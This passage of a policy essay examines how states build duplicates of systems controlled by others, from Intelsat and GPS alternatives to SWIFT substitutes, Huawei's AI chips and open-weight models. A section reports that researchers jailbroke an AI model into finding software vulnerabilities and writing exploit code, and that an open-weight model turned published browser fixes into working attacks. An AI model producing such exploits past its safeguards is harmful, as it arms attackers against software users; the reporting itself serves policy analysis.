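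The members of Eutelsat and Arabsat stayed in Intelsat because their duplicate networks were regional and could not connect Paris to Tokyo or Riyadh to New York. Demand for satellite links was growing fast enough for Intelsat to lose some regional traffic and still expand. Intelsat would also have found it hard to refuse the regional systems, since the Europeans had many votes in the Assembly and their own rocket.

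Intelsat's members could also tolerate another country's telephone satellite because it did not threaten them. A second atomic bomb programme gave its owner a weapon, whether or not it harmed the first programme. Article XIV offers little guidance on such programmes because it exempts satellites used only for national security.

The United States, which had done the most to create Intelsat, also posed the most serious challenge to its position. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that private international satellite systems were in the American national interest. By then the American share of Intelsat had fallen to about a quarter, and American companies wanted to enter the market. The United States gained less from protecting Intelsat than it had in 1964, when it had a majority of the votes.

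To limit the damage to Intelsat, the American government let private operators sell satellite capacity or lease it for long periods, but barred them from connecting it to public telephone networks, which provided most of Intelsat's income. In the ruling, the text of which is published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, American officials conceded that no such rules could be "air-tight". They counted partly on foreign state telephone authorities to enforce the rules. Those authorities had good reason to do so, because they usually owned their countries' shares in Intelsat. The United States relaxed the limits during the 1990s.

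Member governments controlled Intelsat until July 2001, when they turned it into a private company. By then it had more than 140 members, and 18 years had passed since the launch of the first Eutelsat satellite. Private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables both contributed to the change. The cables began carrying transatlantic telephone traffic in 1988, and members could build them without consulting anyone because Article XIV did not apply to cables.

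The company bought PanAmSat in 2006, and SES, a Luxembourg-based satellite operator, took over Intelsat in 2025. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, oversees the public-service obligations that the company inherited. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (June 2026) still called for agreements with SES to fund the organisation and help pay off its debts.

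## Cut-offs of AI chips and models, and the national programmes that followed

In the 1970s the United States could hold back other countries' satellites because it had the rockets. It has similar power over AI today because American companies design the best AI chips and run most of the best models. The government can stop these companies from serving foreigners by using export controls, which are laws that require a licence to supply a product or technology abroad. It has used these controls to keep advanced chips from China since October 2022. For 18 days in June 2026 it used them to deny two new models to every foreign citizen.

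A ban on chips takes effect slowly because buyers can keep using the chips they already have. Sanctions on satellite parts had the same limited effect on GLONASS. A ban on models can take effect within hours, because most people use them over the internet on computers that the developer controls.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first controls in October 2022, covering the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, then designed weaker chips for China that fell just within the limits. A year later BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

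In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to the whole world. It would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, including EU members such as Poland, and controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments protested, and that in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. By then allies had seen that the controls could apply to them as well as to China.

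The United States loosened its policy towards China at the end of 2025. On December 8, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January, with a separate review of each application. The US government takes 25%. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it collects this through a tariff when the chips enter the United States for laboratory tests on their way to China.

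The American government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government held up most of the deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that a limited number of chips were reaching ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

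On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to October 25. That figure is hard to reconcile with the count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because Nvidia would have charged $4,000 each, about a tenth of the price of its newer B300. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or the count is too high.

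That same week BIS extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia, which let them use hardware they could not buy. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

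The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS saw a higher risk of chips being diverted in these countries, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing banned Nvidia chips to China. Many buyers in the five countries now need American permission because of what others might do with the chips, although the countries themselves are not the target of American policy. Foreign banks threatened by American sanctions on Russia are in a similar position.

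### What China built

China's main substitute for Nvidia's chips is the Ascend series from Huawei, a telecommunications company. Huawei started developing the chips before the export controls and first released software for them in 2018. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million and Nvidia will make 5.9 million of its own chips.

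The gap in computing power is much wider, because each Nvidia chip does more. Epoch AI converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for 2026 equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

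Training a model depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic speed, but running one often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. On that measure, the better version of the Ascend 950 roughly equals the H100, and Epoch AI thinks it may match the B300 per dollar. But Huawei's software is less mature, so users get less out of the hardware than its specifications suggest. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

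Huawei also still depends on foreign parts, as Epoch AI's breakdown of its 2026 production shows:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 export controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

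The part of the chip that does the calculating is less of a bottleneck for now. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend production would need 20,000 at most. But SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older ones. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

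Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. It sells a system that links 384 chips and planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but distant chips in the larger Huawei system share connections that can become congested. The gain from adding chips therefore depends heavily on the task and the software.

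### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters of the controls can point to these production figures. China is short of computing power, and its chip makers would be further along if they could buy foreign memory and the best manufacturing machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even in a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of the output Epoch AI projects for Nvidia in 2028.

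Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won in open competition. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that giving up China would harm the American technology industry (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Huang had a lot of revenue at stake, but the controls could plausibly help Huawei. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make their models run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei can use the faults they find to improve its software. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

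The Trump administration relaxed controls on the H200 partly because it feared losing the Chinese market to Huawei, but this did not win the market back. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would add about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. The Chinese government held them up even though Chinese companies were short of computing capacity. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build up demand for Chinese chips.

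This suggests that the controls slowed China by reducing the computing power it could get, and sped up substitution by giving its government another reason to reserve the market for domestic firms. Nobody can measure how much of the preference for domestic firms came from the controls, since China was subsidising its chip industry before 2022 and Huawei had been under American sanctions since 2019.

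Chinese and American models are only months apart, a smaller gap than the shortage would suggest. Access to foreign chips is one likely reason. Technopolis News reports that leading Chinese models show signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, perhaps in data centres outside China. If so, the November 2026 rule, which is meant to close this route, will be a better test of the policy than the earlier controls were.

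### The order of June 12

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
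| June 26 | The department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut out Americans as well. Customers lost the newest model but could still use older ones, including one that was slightly weaker.

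The government cited national security, fearing that attackers could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and that the letter gave no details of the danger. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and fair process. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result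 is correct, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

The order's motive is also disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes a long feud between Anthropic and the administration over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the order as punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. None of these explanations involves pressure on other countries, but foreign customers still lost access. A state that depends on an ally's system therefore has to include accidents and domestic quarrels when it estimates *p*, the chance of a cut-off.

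The June order affected Americans too, as did the deliberate errors once added to the GPS signal. It applied to a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The partial clearance of June 26 was more selective, covering more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A developer that verified its customers in advance could keep serving Americans while foreigners were cut off, which would make a cut-off easier to order.

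The Commerce Department lifted the order in exchange for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to test future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests than before.

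The administration also put pressure on other developers. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. A government can exert this kind of influence without publishing an order, and foreign customers may not know why they are waiting.

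In November BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This was a smaller concession than it seems, because the government still imposed a licence requirement on one company by letter in June, when it was not enforcing the rule.

### What other governments did next

The order came just before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France, where they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how worries about dependence dominated both the summit and a large technology fair in Paris that week.

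In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and other inputs that AI needs. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was assured access to American chips and models, according to Reiners (2026), *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Viola came home without even an informal promise of access, but the EU did get informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML.

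Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks. That is hard to reconcile with the lifting of the order two weeks after the summit, unless Reiners meant the government's new role in testing models before release. Reiners also reports that the EU and Canada were planning to work together to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI, though they had not yet built a model or data centre together.

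Most of the large national programmes began before June 2026, so the order did not cause them, though it gave their supporters a better argument. India approved its AI mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, in public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. These sums are not comparable, because some are government budgets and others include private money that officials hope to attract.

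South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build Korean models, and planned to drop the weakest in stages. The teams had published their first large models by early 2026. India also has home-grown models, and the French company Mistral has sold its own since 2023. These models work, but none is at the frontier. Most of the European data centres were still only planned when the Commission announced its funding, and a data centre alone does not produce a competitive model.

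Governments in the Gulf have concentrated on data centres filled with American chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. In October 2025 South Korea arranged to receive 260,000 Nvidia chips over several years, about 4% of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

A national model trained on Nvidia chips protects its owner from an order like the one in June, because no American company runs it. It gives much less protection against a long ban on chips. Existing data centres would keep working, but the country could not expand them and would fall behind. In November 2026, BIS restored its licence requirement for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

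### Whether Europe should build or bargain

Reiners thinks Europe's fear of a "kill switch" is exaggerated. In Reiners's view, the administration reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool. Reiners adds that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without forcing its most profitable companies to turn customers away. Reiners argues that the United States should guarantee access, which would keep Europeans buying American AI and make them more willing to cooperate against China.

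Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for countries without leading developers, has also emphasised bargaining. Leicht argues that such countries are unlikely to match the frontier, so they should develop things the leading powers need and use them to secure access. Europe has at least one such asset, because TSMC cannot make Nvidia's chips without ASML's machines, and no other company sells equivalents. Withholding the machines would hurt Europe as well as the leading powers, since Europe also buys the chips.

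Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, is a prominent advocate of building European alternatives to American cloud services, software and other digital infrastructure. She helps lead EuroStack, a campaign for such alternatives that wants public authorities to buy more from European suppliers so that these firms have enough customers to grow. People can support this approach without believing that Washington plans to coerce Europe, because the June order showed that Europeans can lose a service through a dispute in which they have no part.

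A guarantee would be worth more to Europe if it were hard to revoke. Roosevelt's secret promises of atomic cooperation did not protect Britain once Congress legislated. A treaty or statute would be safer than an assurance from officials, and it could require notice of withdrawal. The 2004 agreement on GPS and Galileo lets either side withdraw with a year's warning, while Anthropic's customers had none. But the EU could not get even an informal promise when the United States wanted its help with minerals, so a binding one seems a long way off.

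Europe has few developers to build on, which weakens the case for building. Politicians mention Mistral most, but Stanciuc reports that critics elsewhere in the EU consider one French champion a thin basis for a continental strategy. A European model also has to be good enough for people to use. Banks kept using SWIFT while they could, and companies will probably do the same with the best American models, which would leave a European developer short of the revenue it needs to catch up.

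Building and bargaining can also support each other. The prospect of Galileo seems to have helped Europe win joint rules on GPS signals, and a credible European AI model might help similarly even if it were somewhat worse than the American ones. That is presumably part of the appeal of pooling efforts with Canada, or of the wider multinational partnership that researchers at Oxford have proposed.

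### Models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models are an existing, cheaper fallback. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and a government or company can run such a model on its own computers without an internet connection. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, and an export order cannot disable copies already abroad.

An open-weight model's value as a hedge depends on how far it lags behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability for the first part of 2026. The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

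| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is growing. AISI's own measurements suggest it is shrinking, since AISI found a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models if developers tune them for well-known tests. Epoch AI compares the general gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which users would notice but could accept for most purposes.

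Under the insurance rule, a downloaded model looks like a good hedge against losing American models. It avoids a large share of the loss, *s*, and its yearly cost, *C*, is only the price of the computers and staff to run it. It would have helped little in June, when customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, but it would matter much more if the United States cut off all American models.

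The hedge has a weakness, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. A Chinese developer could stop publishing its models, or its government could make it stop. Countries that had downloaded the latest version would keep it, but a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after a year without a new release. They could switch to the best American open model while that remained available. A downloaded model might also contain flaws or biases that testing missed, although one running offline cannot send data back to China.

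Open models also limit what the United States can achieve with an order like the one in June. If downloadable models match frontier models in cybersecurity after six or seven months, keeping foreigners away from a closed model delays attackers by about that long at most. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Results like this give governments a reason to restrict open releases, including governments that might later need open models as a fallback.

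## What the duplicates cost, who uses them and what they changed

The systems described so far took between three and 26 years to build, and nearly all their owners still use the original. The table also includes two weaker cases: NavIC, India's regional navigation system, and INSTEX, a channel European governments set up for trade with Iran. Years are counted from the date given under the trigger.

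| System | Trigger | Years to a working system | Cost | Users | Remaining dependence | Later cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | War planning, 1976 | 19 | $7–10 billion, 2002–2020 | Most new phones, by default | Civilian GPS, foreign parts | GPS no, satellite parts yes |
| BeiDou | Dependence on GPS, 1994 | 9 regional, 26 global | $9–10.6 billion to 2020 | Most new phones, by default | GPS in nearly all phones | No |
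| Galileo | US refusal to share control of GPS, 1999 | 17 | About €21 billion to 2027, with EGNOS | Most new phones, by default | GPS in phones and armed forces | No |
| NavIC | Reported US refusal of GPS data, 1999 | 17 | $525 million | Some phones; reportedly Indian forces | Foreign signals whenever it fails | No |
| SPFS | Proposals to bar Russia from SWIFT, 2014 | 3 | Unknown, probably small | 573 institutions | Accounts at foreign banks | Yes, from 2022 |
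| CIPS | Promotion of the yuan, 2012 | 3 | Unknown | 1,853 institutions | SWIFT messages | No |
| INSTEX | US exit from the Iran deal, 2018 | 2 | Unknown, small | One sale | Complete | Closed in 2023 |
| British bomb | US law of 1946 | 6 | £108 million to 1953 | Britain | US missiles and test site | Began before the project, ended in 1958 |
| Eutelsat | Wish for a European network, 1971 | 12 | No comparable figure | 17 founding countries | Intelsat for other continents | No |
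| Huawei's AI chips | US export controls, 2022 | Already on sale | No comparable figure | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | Nvidia chips, foreign memory | Yes, in stages |

Building times matter because states get little warning. SWIFT gave Iran's banks two days. Russia had more than seven years between the first proposals to exclude it and its exclusion. SPFS took half that time to build, but every navigation system took longer. A government can still build a messaging system in time if it waits for an open threat, but it has to start on navigation satellites before anyone is threatening it, which may be why the triggers for navigation systems look so vague.

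Navigation systems spread because phones use them by default, but a payment system needs the bank at the other end to agree to join. A government can order its domestic banks to join, so SPFS and the Mir card worked well inside Russia and poorly outside it. Similarly, Beijing can reserve the Chinese market for Huawei's chips but can't make foreigners buy them.

The user figures overstate how much anyone relies on a duplicate, since hardly anyone noticed when Galileo failed for six days.

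The table also makes duplicates look more successful than they are, because systems that survive become well known. Britain's cancelled satellite constellation left little behind, and most countries that rely on GPS never began one of their own. GLONASS would have looked like a failure in 2001, when it had about six working satellites. Including NavIC and INSTEX partly corrects this bias.

### NavIC

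Indian accounts usually trace NavIC to the Kargil war of 1999, when India fought Pakistani forces in Kashmir. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years*, the United States denied India GPS access that would have revealed where the Pakistani army was. GPS cannot locate an opposing army, because a receiver works out only its own position. India may have asked for satellite images or for the accurate military GPS signal instead.

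There is little evidence for any refusal. Ajey Lele, an Indian analyst of space policy, knows of no official public information about one, only a few references in the media. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* qualifies the claim with "reportedly" and cites a newspaper article from 2014, 15 years after the war. Lele adds that India started developing the system only around 2010. Like the story of China's lost missiles, this one became prominent long after the event, when the country needed an explanation for its national system.

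NavIC is cheap because it is regional. Its satellites stay over the Indian side of the Earth, so seven are enough to cover India and about 1,500 kilometres around it. The system cost $525 million, according to ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS*. That is about a twentieth of what China spent on BeiDou up to 2020.

India has struggled to keep the satellites working. ThePrint counted only four of the 11 as functional. When the atomic clock on one satellite stopped in 2026, three were left, one too few for a receiver to find its position. SatNews' *ISRO Deploys First Geostationary Earth Imager* (2026) reported at the end of August that the constellation was still below its minimum. Service returned on December 3, after India's space agency, ISRO, brought a new satellite into operation, according to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising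 NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026).

NavIC has four satellites and no spare. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, says in Prokerala's *India now has 4 navigation satellites, 5 more launches scheduled* that uninterrupted and accurate service needs seven. Two more are almost ready and another awaits approval. If each satellite had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the service within the year would be 34% with four satellites and about 0.3% with seven, any four of which are enough.

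India also neglected users. The Space Review describes satellites that sat idle for years because nobody had planned the ground network ordinary users needed. India's state auditor criticised delays and cost overruns. In 2022 the government told phone makers to support NavIC. Unlike the first satellites, the newest ones broadcast in the band that GPS uses for its main civil signal, which should make NavIC easier to add to phones.

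According to RNT Foundation's *China Has Built A Triad Of Satellites, Towers And Fibre* (2026), India's armed forces have reportedly moved from GPS to NavIC. If so, they presumably had to return to a foreign signal while NavIC was down.

### INSTEX

Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX in January 2019, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and brought back its sanctions. European banks were afraid to handle Iranian payments, so INSTEX was meant to let companies trade with Iran without sending money across its border.

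Suppose a German importer owes an Iranian pistachio exporter €1 million, and an Iranian hospital owes a French drug maker the same amount. INSTEX would have the German importer pay the French drug maker. A partner company in Tehran would have the hospital pay the pistachio exporter. Both sellers would get paid without any bank transferring money between Europe and Iran.

This works only for the portion of trade that balances. If Europeans bought €100 million of Iranian goods and sold €300 million, INSTEX could match €100 million and would have to find the other €200 million elsewhere. Europeans stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, after Washington cancelled the waivers that had allowed it. Europe was then selling Iran far more than it bought, and European governments never gave INSTEX the euros to cover the difference.

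INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it on March 9, 2023.

The UK government's official statement, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), blames Iran alone. It says that exporters wanted to use the channel but that Tehran blocked every deal after the first for political reasons. Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure* reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed Europe's lack of will.

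Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, written by an early advocate of the scheme, accepts that Iran was uncooperative but mostly blames the Europeans. It says they invested very little, and that officials in finance ministries and central banks resisted a project meant to blunt American sanctions. INSTEX began seeking a French banking licence in 2021, but the effort stopped early in 2022.

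The advocate's account is more convincing, since Iran had little reason to help a channel that could not handle oil and had no euros of its own. But money alone might not have saved the channel, because a European company with a large American business would still have risked sanctions by trading with Iran through any channel.

### Why coercion drives other states away

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why many governments would want duplicates at once, even though duplicates often look wasteful. The model has one dominant state and many identical smaller countries, whose banks combine two payment services. The dominant state's global service improves as banks in any country use it more. Each country's home service improves only with use at home, and foreigners cannot use it.

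Events follow a fixed order. First, each government taxes or subsidises its own banks' use of the two services, and it can't change this later. Then the dominant state makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must hand over money, or change which services it uses, or lose access to the global service. It accepts if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is its profit with access, T the payment demanded and V° its profit with the home service alone. The dominant state therefore sets T equal to V − V°, and takes everything the bank gains from access.

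In an invented example, a country's banks earn 100 with both services and 60 with the home service alone, so the dominant state takes 40 and leaves them 60. Their government foresees that any gain from the global service will go abroad, so it tries to raise what the banks earn with the home service alone. It bans the global service and subsidises the home one, which improves with use, and the 60 becomes perhaps 70. Other governments do the same, and the dominant state collects nothing.

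Each ban also hurts the countries that remain. The quality of the global service depends on average use across countries, so if ten countries use it equally and one leaves, the other nine lose a tenth of that quality and have less reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". All the smaller countries end up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce them, because each government ignores the damage its withdrawal does to the others.

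The dominant state can do better by committing to limit what it takes. If it commits to taking only 10% of what banks earn with access, they keep 90, more than the 70 they would earn alone, so their governments let them stay. The dominant state then collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can serve as such commitments. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which capped any member's vote at 40%, is a possible example, although the other members had pushed for change.

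In the model, the promise holds by assumption. In practice, making it hold is the difficult part, because a government that can cut others off can often also leave the agreement that forbids it.

This version predicts complete withdrawal because of its assumptions, especially that the dominant state takes the whole gain. The paper's more general version predicts only a tendency to withdraw, which fits the table better, since most owners of duplicates still use the original. SWIFT's traffic has also grown since Russia and China opened their own networks, so there is no sign of a doom loop there yet.

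The theory also fits payments much better than navigation. Governments spent a lot of money on duplicate satellite constellations, but these did not damage GPS, which works just as well when a phone also uses BeiDou.

A second paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), explains why the United States might press foreign banks individually rather than through their governments. In the paper, a firm deciding whether to drop a rival state's technology considers only its own loss. Its departure also makes the technology less useful to everyone else, so the next firm is easier to persuade. The American warnings about SPFS and Mir had this advantage. Pressing a government works better when the dominant state has power over some firms but wants to change the behaviour of others, because the government can make those others change.

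### How much a small alternative matters

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power the United States and China had in 2019. They measure power as the profit that firms in a country would lose if they lost access to what the dominant state controls, after finding the best substitutes they could. If the dominant state controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply of something, withdrawing it multiplies the price of that foreign supply by

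(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one foreign supplier can replace another. They use 1.78 for finance, which is hard to replace, and 6 for other goods and services. At a share of 90%, the price rises 19-fold for finance but only 1.6-fold for the rest.

The table below applies their method to finance. In the last column, firms can also switch to domestic finance, and spending matches the average country's, with 5% of the total going to finance and 17% of that going abroad.

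| Share of foreign finance controlled | Price of foreign finance after a cut-off | Loss of firms' profits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 3% |
| 80% | 8 times | 7% |
| 90% | 19 times | 11% |
| 95% | 47 times | 14% |
| 99% | 366 times | 23% |

The United States and its allies together supply 78% of the average country's foreign finance. By this calculation, losing it would cost firms about 7% of their profits. Losing the 22% that the United States supplies alone would cost them about 1%, and losing China's 5% would cost them 0.2%. American financial power therefore depends heavily on allies, including the European governments that have jurisdiction over SWIFT. China's power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods.

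Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival with a 10% share could take an "enormous" amount of power from the American-led group. In the table, a fall in share from 90% to 80% reduces the loss from 11% to 7%, or by about a third. That is a large effect for a small competitor, but smaller than "enormous" suggests.

Writers who expect the dollar to stay dominant emphasise how hard it is to get users to switch systems. Chang (2024) calls fears that CIPS will bring down the dollar "premature", because a payment system depends on its membership, and cites INSTEX as a warning. Al Majalla's *New battle over money emerges at Jackson Hole* adds that a credible alternative needs complete financial infrastructure that works every day, including in a crisis. Vansteenkiste (2025) notes that CIPS is still small beside SWIFT.

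Clayton and colleagues accept that the alternatives are small, but reply that a country under pressure needs another option, and that a modest alternative can provide one without replacing the dollar. Both sides could be right, since one is talking about market share and the other about the power to coerce.

A better objection to the 10% argument is that its method treats every supplier outside the American-led group as available in a crisis. Large Chinese banks reduced their business with Russia in 2024 because they feared American sanctions. If the group controls 84% of a country's foreign finance and the suppliers of half the rest obey its threats, it effectively controls 92%. An alternative therefore reduces the group's control much less if the banks that run it also need dollars.

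### Whether duplicates deter cut-offs

A duplicate should in theory make threats less profitable. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis in which the target's concession is

x = ½(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the political pressure that the crisis puts on the target's government and Lⱼ the pressure on the coercer's. If these are 10 and 2, the target concedes 4. If a domestic alternative lowers the first figure to 6, it concedes 2.

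No owner of a duplicate navigation system has clearly lost access to GPS since building it. This is weak evidence that the duplicates deter exclusion, because hardly any other country has lost access either, and the best-known accounts of such losses are doubtful. China's continued access to SWIFT is also weak evidence of deterrence, because excluding China would disrupt so much trade.

SPFS had been fully operational for about five years by 2022, but it did not deter the EU from cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT that year. The EU spared some banks at first because of its energy imports, not because of SPFS.

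Russia's preparations may still have reduced the damage. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American-led group's share of Russia's foreign finance fell from about 93% before 2014 to about 84%, and that the group's financial power over Russia roughly halved. If Russia had the average country's spending pattern, the change in share alone would have reduced that power by about a third. The rest of the decline presumably reflects Russia's lower spending on foreign finance in general. The researchers warn that the data are incomplete and inconclusive, and one of their alternative sources shows little change in the share. The estimate also covers all foreign finance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SPFS.

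Building a duplicate can even hasten a cut-off. Britain's plans for its own reactors gave American officials another reason to stop sharing atomic information. A state that controls a system may also use its leverage before a rival's alternative is ready. The United States kept tightening its chip controls for several years while Huawei increased production.

There is better evidence that duplicates help a state regain access. Britain's bomb helped it regain access to American weapon designs in 1958, and competition from Huawei helped persuade the United States to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In both cases, refusing access had become less useful because the other side could already make its own version.

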